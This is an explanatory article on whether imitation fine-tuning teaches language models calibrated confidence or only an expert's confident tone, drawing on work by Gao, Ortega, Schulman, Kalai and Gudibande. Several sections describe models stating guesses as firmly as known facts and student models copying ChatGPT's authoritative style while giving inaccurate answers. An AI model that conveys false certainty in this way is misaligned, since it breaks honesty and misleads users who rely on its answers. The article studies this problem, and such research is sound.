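# Does fine-tuning on expert answers teach a language model calibrated uncertainty, or only how experts sound?

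## What is imitation fine-tuning, and what does it mean for a model to be calibrated?

Imitation fine-tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a language model on example answers written by a person or a stronger model (the demonstrator). Training raises the probability that the model will write the same answers. In robotics, the same idea is called behaviour cloning. A doctor who writes sample replies to medical questions will state some things flatly and qualify others with "probably" or "I'm not certain", and the model is trained on those words along with the rest. It is harder to tell whether the model learns when to use them, because the doctor's doubts depend on the doctor's own knowledge, which differs from the information stored in the model.

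### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by drawing a token from that distribution, adding it to the text and repeating the process. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of general text and adjust its parameters so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" as an example. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, while a fine-tuned model would reply that the capital is Paris.

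For the fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of a prompt *x* and a demonstrated answer *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*<sub>T</sub>. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of each demonstrated token given the prompt and the demonstrated tokens before it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

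Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with parameters θ. A demonstrated token adds nothing to the loss if the model already gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Developers usually count only the answer's tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that they set the loss on the prompt to zero because the model should learn to write replies and doesn't need to predict the user's question.

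Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe the same loss by its target in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*. At each position, the target gives the demonstrated token probability 1 and every other token 0, and the push on each token's raw score equals the target minus the model's current probability. If the demonstrator wrote "probably" where the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the push on "probably" is 0.8 upwards, and the push on every other token is downwards and equal to that token's probability. The push depends only on the target and the model's current probabilities, so it is the same size whether the model would have got the answer right or wrong on its own.

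Over many examples, these pushes average out. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) writes the objective as an expectation over an "expert policy", the distribution from which the demonstrator's answers come. A model that minimised this loss perfectly would reproduce that distribution. If demonstrators hedge on 30 out of 100 questions that the model cannot tell apart, it minimises the loss by giving the hedge a probability of 30% on each of them.

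In imitation fine-tuning, the model is never graded on answers it writes itself. Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, describe this as a convenience, since nobody has to design a reward, but also as the method's main limit, because the model learns to match the behaviour in the data and cannot reliably do better than the demonstrator.

In reward-based training, the language model writes its own answers. A model of human preferences or an automatic check scores each answer, and the score determines how the language model's probabilities change. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the two objectives: imitation fine-tuning averages the log-probability of an expert's response, while reward-based training averages the reward on the model's own responses.

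Developers mostly use both imitation and reward-based training, starting with imitation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the early recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT began with about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, before any reward-based stage. Tülu 3, a later and fully open recipe, began with about a million, mostly from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, so the "expert" is now often another model. Because a released assistant has gone through several kinds of training, how it expresses confidence is weak evidence of what imitation taught it, unless somebody tested it before the later stages.

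### Three things called calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. This means that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. Checking this requires knowing how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was correct. Correctness is often easy to determine, but confidence is harder to measure because a language model expresses it in at least three ways (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*).

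One measure of a model's confidence is token probability, the probability the model assigns to each token it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This is simple for a multiple-choice question, where the answer is a single letter. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) address this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence. On this measure, they found that most base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, without reasoning first.

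Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the loss. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite answer to each of a set of questions, but is right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from the favourites would lower the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that real base models get close to this point, and their experiments support the assumption. The argument applies to the probabilities from which the model's answers are drawn. The loss on a sentence such as "I am 80% sure" is computed as it is for any other text, so the stated percentage would have to become accurate in some other way.

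That sentence is an example of stated confidence, the certainty a model expresses in its text. Stated confidence may be a number or a hedge, which is a word or phrase that signals doubt, such as "probably" or "I think". A firm sentence with no hedge also counts as stating high confidence. Readers see stated confidence but not token probabilities. To measure a hedge, researchers have to convert it into a number.

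Abstention is declining to answer, typically with "I don't know". The model gives only a decision, not a confidence value, so the test is different. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the test as two refusal rates, which should be high on questions whose answers the model does not know and low on questions whose answers it knows. A model can trivially perfect the first rate by always refusing, or the second by never refusing.

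A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite cases in both directions, including instruction-tuned models whose stated confidence is better calibrated than their raw token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in four models. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 0.16 to 0.27 on average, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for a confidence signal that the researchers had corrected in a separate calibration step. The correction gave the second signal an advantage, so the gap is not a pure comparison of stated confidence with internal probabilities.

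Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a starker split between stated confidence and abstention in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds λ/(1+λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost every question at every penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano averaged −0.69 on a normalised score at penalties of 10 and above. When Wang and colleagues instead applied the threshold to the model's stated confidence to decide which questions it should answer, the score rose to −0.004.

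That improvement is weaker evidence that the stated confidence is accurate than it seems. A model that declined every question would score zero, and GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 0.5, which was far above its accuracy but still far below the threshold for answering. Even such inaccurate confidence was low enough to justify abstaining, but the model answered anyway. Abstention is sometimes more closely related to correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that, in every combination of model and dataset it covers, models abstained more often on questions they had earlier got wrong than on those they had got right.

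### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Three measures recur in research on confidence. To see how they differ, suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

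The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A lower ECE or Brier score is better, as is a higher AUROC.

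| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 1 on the seven right, 0 on the three wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 on the seven right, 0.95 on the three wrong | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1 |

When the model gives every answer a confidence of 0.7, all ten answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is 0. The Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. All 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. This model is calibrated on average, but its confidence doesn't help the reader tell which answers are right. The model in the second row has the same ECE and is ideal. In the third row, confidence ranks the answers perfectly, but a reader who took 0.95 literally would be badly misled about the three errors.

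The Brier score reflects both kinds of failure. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it breaks down into terms for calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on accuracy and here is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution measures how well the confidence values separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is subtracted from the score. It is 0 for the constant model, which leaves the full 0.21, and 0.21 for the ideal model, which cancels the uncertainty term. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. The 0.28 in the table assumes ten bins of equal width, which put 0.95 and 0.99 together. With separate bins for those two values, it would be 0.29.

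A well-calibrated model can realistically have only middling discrimination, and it must then withhold many correct answers to avoid most of its errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions.

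*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the model. If the constant model is given harder questions and gets only three in ten right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.4, even though the model has not changed. A model can therefore be well calibrated on questions like those in its fine-tuning data and poorly calibrated on others.

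### Whose knowledge do the hedges follow?

None of these measures shows where a model's confidence comes from. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) illustrated this with a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. They gave 100,000 questions random difficulties and generated ten answers to each, with answers to harder questions less likely to be right. They then scored a confidence estimate that used the question's difficulty and ignored the answer. This estimate had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A fine-tuned model could score nearly as well if it had learned from its demonstrator which questions are hard, provided the same questions are hard for the model.

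Something similar may be true of released models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 of them whether they could answer given questions, then compared the models in pairs. If the replies reflect each model's own abilities, a model that replied yes should do better on that question than one that replied no. It hardly did, once they allowed for some models being better overall. On factual questions, the models largely shared the same ranking of questions by difficulty, but differed in how hard a question had to be before they switched from yes to no. The test used a single yes-or-no reply per question, which is a coarse measure, and Moran and Whiting also cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. The result also doesn't isolate imitation as the cause, given everything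 else in these models' training.

Here, a model knows an answer if it reliably produces the right one. How difficult a question is in general is a separate matter from whether a particular model knows the answer. Yona and colleagues ask that hedges track the model's internal state for each specific answer. The model should answer firmly when it would give the same answer if asked again, and hedge when it might well contradict itself. Such a model can still be firmly wrong if it gives the same wrong answer every time.

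The question is whether, after imitation fine-tuning, a model's hedges and firm statements vary with what that model knows or only with the kind of question on which the demonstrator used them. Suppose the demonstrator tended to write "probably" when giving the birth years of minor composers, and the base model reliably gives the right year for one such composer but guesses for another. If fine-tuning has taught the model only to hedge on this kind of question, it will write "probably" equally often in both answers. If fine-tuning has tied the word to the model's own knowledge, the model will state the first year firmly and hedge the second. Another test is to use the same demonstrations to fine-tune two base models with different gaps in their knowledge. If each model's hedges follow its own knowledge, the two should hedge in different places when asked the same questions.

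## Why might a model copy an expert's confidence without the expert's knowledge?

Leo Gao's 2021 post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* gives a theoretical reason to expect a model to copy an expert's confidence without the expert's knowledge. The expert writes from everything they know, while the model has only the prompt and what its parameters store. Fine-tuning still trains the model to write the same words, so it will sound too sure where it knows less than the expert and not sure enough where it knows more.

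### Imitation as guessing

Let *h* stand for the information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. Gao's argument rests on a standard rule of probability, which he writes as P(x) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(x|h)P(h), with x for the demonstrator's text. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for the answer, as in the loss above, the rule becomes:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

The probability of an answer is its average probability over the possible values of *h*, weighted by how likely each value is. A perfect imitator without access to *h* reproduces this average.

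Suppose doctors look at a scan before answering each question about a lump, but the training data contain only the questions and answers. In 70% of cases the scan shows a benign lump and the doctor writes "It's benign". In the other 30% the doctor writes "It's malignant". A model that can't tell the cases apart minimises its loss by giving the first sentence a probability of 0.7 and the second a probability of 0.3.

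The model's answers are exactly what you would get by inventing a scan result, with a 70% chance of benign, and then writing what a doctor who had seen that result would write. Gao argues that perfect imitation amounts to this procedure, though the model need not invent a scan anywhere inside its network. Every answer is as unhedged as the doctor's, but only 58% are right (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The model never replies that it needs to see the scan, because no doctor in the data had a reason to write that.

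In Gao's example, a person with good common sense seldom needs to ask about everyday matters. A model with less common sense that copies this person will ask just as seldom, and will fill the gaps with guesses that it then treats as facts. If the model instead knows more than the demonstrator, it will ask for information it doesn't need or hedge on answers it reliably gets right. Gao considers this second error less dangerous, though it wastes effort and can lead people to underestimate the model. The same model can make both errors in different subjects.

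A model can also copy an expert's unwarranted confidence when both have seen the same information but the expert reasons better. Gao imagines a task that offers a calculator, with a small penalty for using it. A person who is good at mental arithmetic will mostly skip the calculator, so a model that copies this person will mostly skip it too, and will get sums wrong if it is bad at arithmetic.

In theory, developers could prevent the error by putting everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt. Gao thinks this is impractical because people rely on so much knowledge that they never write down. He also stresses that if the developers leave something out, the answer reads the same whether the model had learned the missing fact or guessed it.

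Gao cites the false statements that GPT-2 and GPT-3 often produced as evidence that this happens in practice. This evidence is weak, since those models learned from general text and may have repeated errors in it. The argument itself is stronger, because its conclusion follows from the formula if a model lacks *h* and matches the demonstrator's distribution. We still don't know how closely real fine-tuning matches that distribution or how much of *h* the model lacks.

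### When the model's own words count as evidence

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) applied the same formula to models that learn to act from recorded demonstrations. They extended the analysis of the error by asking what such a model infers after it has acted on a guess.

In the smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The model learns from many such rounds but never sees the prize's location in advance. It predicts well as long as it only watches. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a 50% chance of containing the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right because the expert knew where the prize was.

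Then the model has to choose. It picks a box at random, as its 50% estimates imply, and applies the inference that worked before: the chosen box always holds the prize, so this one must. The true chance is still 50%. In symbols, with θ for the location and *a* for the choice, the model uses P(prize | *a*) = 1 where it should use

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a)\,P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

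The notation *do*(*a*) marks a choice as an action that the model took without knowing θ. Such a choice carries no information about the location, unlike an expert's choice, which is an observation.

A language model can make this mistake because everything it writes is added to its input in the same form as text that people wrote. If it guesses a name and states it flatly, it may well continue as if it were an expert who had known the name, adding dates and details to match. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined fast-food assistant that goes back to offering cheeseburgers after the customer has twice said the menu is tacos.

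They also simulated a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's data pulled the best arm 60% of the time. When the model treated its own past pulls as evidence about which arm was best, it mostly pulled a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it settled on the best arm within twenty rounds in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often the error occurs, but they show how a random early choice can reinforce itself.

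Guessing the hidden information and acting on it is a known strategy called Thompson sampling, and Ortega and colleagues do not object to it. It works for an agent that can see the results and adjust. Someone who relies on a single answer cannot adjust this way, so Gao's complaint applies even when the model writes only one sentence. Ortega and colleagues add that the error is small when the model's observations, such as the user's prompt, already reveal most of the hidden information.

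### Facts the model never learned

In the scan example, the missing information is evidence about one patient. Missing information can also be a fact that the demonstrator remembers and the model never learned. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, based his version of the argument on this second case in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley, which Berkeley News covered in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*.

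According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers from it. One demonstration might give "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If the graph contains this fact, the model learns to output facts it has stored. Another might give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that fact isn't in the graph, the model learns to guess, even though the demonstrated answer is correct.

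Conversely, The Decoder reported, training on incorrect answers can make the model withhold information. The clearest case is when the demonstrated answer is "I don't know" but the graph contains the real answer. The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid either error, because they don't know what the graph contains. Schulman concluded that imitation can teach a model how to express doubt, challenge a premise or admit an error, but not when to do so. He recommended reward-based training to teach the timing, but whether that works needs separate evidence.

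Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and explained a step it depends on. When a model doesn't know a demonstrated answer, it may simply memorise the answer to that question, which is harmless but not very useful. If it generalises instead, it learns to make something up when it has no answer. Developers want models to generalise, since they can't demonstrate every question in advance. Goldberg says the argument "provably holds", but he doesn't show how much a real model memorises and how much it generalises, which only experiments on unfamiliar facts can settle.

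Goldberg limits the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory. If the task is to summarise a text in the prompt, the model and the demonstrator work from the same text, so the model has much less to guess. He also doubts that developers can fix the problem by giving the model examples of declining to answer. Because they don't know what the model knows, they can teach it to decline a whole category, such as every question about people, but this is a poor substitute for declining the questions it can't answer.

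Schulman and Goldberg applied the argument to developers who were fine-tuning small public models on ChatGPT's answers. Schulman predicted that a small model would learn to hallucinate more often from such data, because it holds fewer facts. Goldberg predicted that the student model would make up facts that OpenAI's model had learned and it hadn't, and that it might abstain on questions that it could answer and OpenAI's model couldn't. Even a teacher that abstains carefully may not pass the habit on, because its abstentions mark the gaps in its own knowledge, and the student has different gaps.

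### How far off would the firm answers be?

An expert answers 100 questions, 95 of them firmly, and gets those 95 right. A model fine-tuned on this expert's answers then answers 100 similar questions. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses the other 40, with a one-in-ten chance of getting each guess right, so on average it gets 60 + 4 = 64 right.

If the model copies the firm tone on 95 questions regardless of its own knowledge, 64% of those answers are right, the same as its overall accuracy. A reader who has learned that this expert's firm answers are always right will be misled by more than a third of the model's firm answers. The five hedged answers are also right 64% of the time, so the hedges don't help the reader spot the model's errors.

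Imitation can do somewhat better than this, because the model can lower its loss by using any clue that helps it predict the expert's words. Suppose the five questions on which the expert hedged are all among the 40 that the model doesn't know, and the model can tell which questions it doesn't know. It would then predict the expert better by hedging only on questions from those 40. But the expert answered 35 of them firmly, so the model would hedge on only one in eight of them and answer all the other questions firmly. Its firm answers would be right 67% of the time (63.5 out of 95).

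| How the model places its hedges | Firm answers | Right when firm | Right when hedged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the expert's rate, regardless of its own knowledge | 95 | 64% | 64% | 0.5 |
| At the expert's rate, only on questions it doesn't know | 95 | 67% | 10% | 0.56 |
| On every question it doesn't know | 60 | 100% | 10% | 0.97 |

In the AUROC column, a firm answer counts as more confident than a hedged one. Even in the second row, the favourable case, the model hedges far too rarely, because the expert's doubts determine how often it hedges. To match the third row, it would have to hedge on 40 questions, but the demonstrations contain only five hedges.

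Copying an expert's confidence can also make a model underconfident. Suppose the expert answers only 60 of 100 questions firmly, while the model knows the answers to 95. If the model hedges as often as the expert, regardless of what it knows, it will hedge on 40 answers, and about 96% of those will be right.

### Doesn't the loss already produce calibrated probabilities?

The main objection to Gao is that the training loss, negative log-probability, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, while an overconfident forecast of 0.99 has an expected loss of 1.39. A model trained on this loss should therefore learn calibrated probabilities, which seems to contradict the claim that imitation does not reward calibration.

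Some evidence supports the objection. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated depends on this loss. Imitation fine-tuning uses the same loss, so they predicted that it could preserve calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after imitation fine-tuning, and a version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison covers a single family of models, and their prediction applies only to questions like those in the training data. The prediction also assumes that the model can estimate, before answering, how likely it is to give each answer. Base models were poorly calibrated on maths problems that they reasoned through before answering.

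Gao's argument and the objection are compatible, because they concern different kinds of confidence. Suppose someone asks who designed a certain bridge, and the model has ten candidates that it can't choose between. The expert's answer was firm and named one person. The loss on that answer splits into two parts:

$$-\log P(\text{firm wording} \mid x)\; -\; \log P(\text{name} \mid x, \text{firm wording})$$

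The first part is lowest when the model uses firm wording as often as the expert did on questions like this one, say 95% of the time. The second is lowest when the model gives each of the ten names 10%. Both probabilities are then calibrated, because the expert was firm on 95% of such questions and a name given 10% is right one time in ten. But the target for the wording doesn't depend on the 10%. When the model answers, it draws one wording and one name, which usually produces a sentence such as "The designer was Hollis", and the reader can't tell from it that nine other names were just as likely.

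Someone who asked the same question ten times would see six or seven different names on average and could infer the model's doubt. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence through this kind of repeated sampling, but an ordinary user sees only one answer. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) calls a reply faithful if the decisiveness of each assertion in it matches the model's own confidence in that assertion. In the bridge example, the assertion is fully decisive but the model's confidence in it is 10%, so the reply is not faithful.

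Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reported a real case of this pattern in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. DeepSeek-V3 is a released model, so the example can't show that imitation was the cause.

Their theory bears more directly on the objection because it implies that a calibrated model has to make some false statements. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For each question, the training text gives the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise "I don't know". Suppose it gives a date 90% of the time. Asked about someone whose birthday never appeared in the text, a model that matches these frequencies will output "I don't know" 10% of the time. The other 90% of the time, it will output one of 365 dates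 and almost always be wrong. This happens even though the training text contains no errors and includes examples of abstention. The model has learned how often to abstain, but it can't learn from the text that it should always abstain when asked about this person's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate must be at least roughly the share of training examples whose question is answered only once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should state false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The bound weakens as the model becomes less calibrated. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but its probabilities no longer match the text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reached a similar conclusion without prompts or abstentions. Both results concern pretraining, but the version with prompts treats the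 training data as valid dialogues, much like the data for fine-tuning one model on another's replies.

The objection therefore corrects Gao's wording more than his conclusion, since imitation encourages calibrated token probabilities but not calibrated stated confidence.

### Would more training close the gap?

A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay argued that Schulman's explanation holds only if fine-tuning changes the network's last few layers and leaves its stored facts unchanged. Developers usually update the whole network, or train a small set of additional weights with a method such as LoRA. Training on "Solo" would then also teach the model the film's title, so its answer would no longer be a guess. The reader compared this to pretraining, which he thought does not teach a model to make things up.

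The objection is right about that one question, but users mostly ask about other things. If 40 of 100 demonstrated answers are new to the model, it may learn all 40 and still know the answers to only 60 of the next 100 questions. Learning "Solo" helps with one question, while the habit of answering firmly can carry over to all of them. The comparison with pretraining also fails if Kalai and colleagues are right, since their proof shows that a model can produce false statements even when it is trained on error-free text and all its weights are free to change. Experiments are needed to determine how quickly a model absorbs new facts and what happens to its other answers meanwhile. Kalai and colleagues cite one in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

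Another commenter pointed out that in the InstructGPT paper, models fine-tuned by imitation hallucinated less than both the base models and models that also had reward-based training. A reply noted that the advantage over reward-based training held only for the largest model. These results count against the claim that imitation makes a model hallucinate more overall, but they are compatible with Gao's argument, because a model can make fewer false statements than before and still state the remaining ones as firmly as the true ones.

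Gao expected the problem to persist even in models with superhuman abilities, because a larger model trained on the same objective has the same target. *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis* (2022) gives a reason to expect larger models to do better. People wear shorts and eat ice cream when it is sunny, and a model whose training data never mentions the sun may link the two directly. According to this argument, larger models compress their training data better, and such shallow links become too inefficient to keep.

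Better compression could help when the data contain clues to what the demonstrator knew, but it can't recover information missing from the data, such as a scan the demonstrator saw. A larger model also knows more facts, so it has less to guess, but once it knows more than its demonstrators, copying their hedges makes it too cautious. Better token probabilities wouldn't help either, because the remaining problem is expressing them in words. Nakkiran and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and calibration error when base models answered without reasoning first, and models with under a billion parameters were already well calibrated.

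Ortega and colleagues argue that the bias they describe persists however much data the model has and however complex the patterns it can represent. They propose that the model act first and the expert then show what they would have done in the same situation. A fixed set of recordings can't provide this, because it leaves out what the expert knew. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, developers can't switch to a recording that begins with the model's choice, because the expert in that recording may have known something different. Even recordings of every possible sequence wouldn't solve this, and they call learning from recordings alone an open problem. Their remedy would correct what the model infers after a guess, but the first guess would still imitate someone who knew the answer.

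*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) addresses a separate problem, which is that ordinary cloning can fit a small set of demonstrations too exactly. In the simplest case, the cloned model takes each action with a probability equal to the share of times the demonstrator took it in that situation. If the demonstrator went left three times and never right, the model will never go right, so later reward-based training can't reveal whether going right works better.

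Wagenmaker and colleagues' method instead estimates a range of ways the demonstrator might behave, given the demonstrations so far. For example, if every split between left and right was equally plausible at the start, then after three moves to the left there is a 20% chance that the next is to the right. In tests on simulated and real robots, the method made later reward-based training more effective without making the starting model worse. The added uncertainty is about what the demonstrator would do, and it shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. With enough demonstrations, the method becomes nearly the same as ordinary cloning, so a language model trained this way on many firm answers would also learn to be firm about facts it doesn't know.

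## What do models learn from a stronger model's answers?

By 2023, developers had released several small public models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Vicuna's developers claimed it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Goldberg had predicted that models trained this way would invent facts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained their own models on ChatGPT's answers to test what imitation teaches. The models quickly picked up ChatGPT's style, including its authoritative tone, but they became more accurate on factual questions only when their training questions closely resembled the test questions.

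### Sounding like ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues collected ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online: about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. They fine-tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion) using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The fine-tuned models had no reward-based training, so any difference from their base models comes from imitation.

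About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had improved in part, since the base models often failed to follow the instruction at all. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the data grew. On tests with known answers, the students did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. These tests covered exam questions, programming, school mathematics and Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%.

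Gudibande and colleagues attributed the high ratings to style. They compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. As a baseline, they measured how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt matched each other.

| Measure of style | Base LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
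| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The use of lists kept growing up to the largest amount of data. The tone had already reached ChatGPT's level at 20 million tokens.

One prompt asked how actor-critic improves over REINFORCE. Both methods train on rewards, but REINFORCE learns from them directly, while actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, which makes the updates less noisy by estimating how much reward to expect. ChatGPT's answer gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and was mostly correct. The student's answer had the same three parts, but Gudibande and colleagues judged it completely inaccurate. For example, its list claimed that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action,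 although REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

### Training on similar questions

In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues trained student models only on factual questions and answers. To generate the data, they showed ChatGPT five examples at a time, asked it to write more like them, and collected 6,000. These models did much better on Natural Questions than models trained on the far larger set of general conversations.

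| Accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17% | 20% |
| Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Trained on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT, the teacher, scored 31%, 11 points above the larger student's base model. The student closed 7 of those points. Imitation can therefore raise accuracy as well as change the tone, at least on a narrow task.

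It is less clear whether the student learned new facts or became better at producing facts it already had. The benchmark credits only exact matches with the reference answer, so practice at giving bare answers such as "Frank Sinatra" could raise the score by itself. This rule could also explain part of the drop in score after training on general conversations, which Gudibande and colleagues attribute to a conflict between conversational data and the benchmarks. Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the test prompt already asked for one or two words and gave three examples. Similar questions may also have inflated the score, because the seed questions came from the benchmark's validation set and some of ChatGPT's new questions may have been close to those in the test.

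The students also got better at summarising news articles, as measured by a score that counts words shared with a reference summary. The 13-billion base model scored 27.3. Fine-tuning on general conversations raised this to 30.7, and fine-tuning on ChatGPT's summaries of other texts raised it to 33.6. ChatGPT scored 39.9. This fits Goldberg's exception for summaries, which a student doesn't have to write from memory.

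Using a larger base model raised accuracy far more than adding general conversations did. Gudibande and colleagues infer that ChatGPT's advantage comes mostly from pretraining, which a fine-tuning set a thousand times smaller can't replace. They did not know what was in ChatGPT's pretraining data and warn that it may have included some of the test questions, which would make ChatGPT's advantage look larger than it was.

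### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a general form of this explanation, the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

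Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reward-based training, to produce a model called LIMA. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange and other online communities, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. The questions varied widely, but the answers shared one style. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They also generally preferred LIMA to a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

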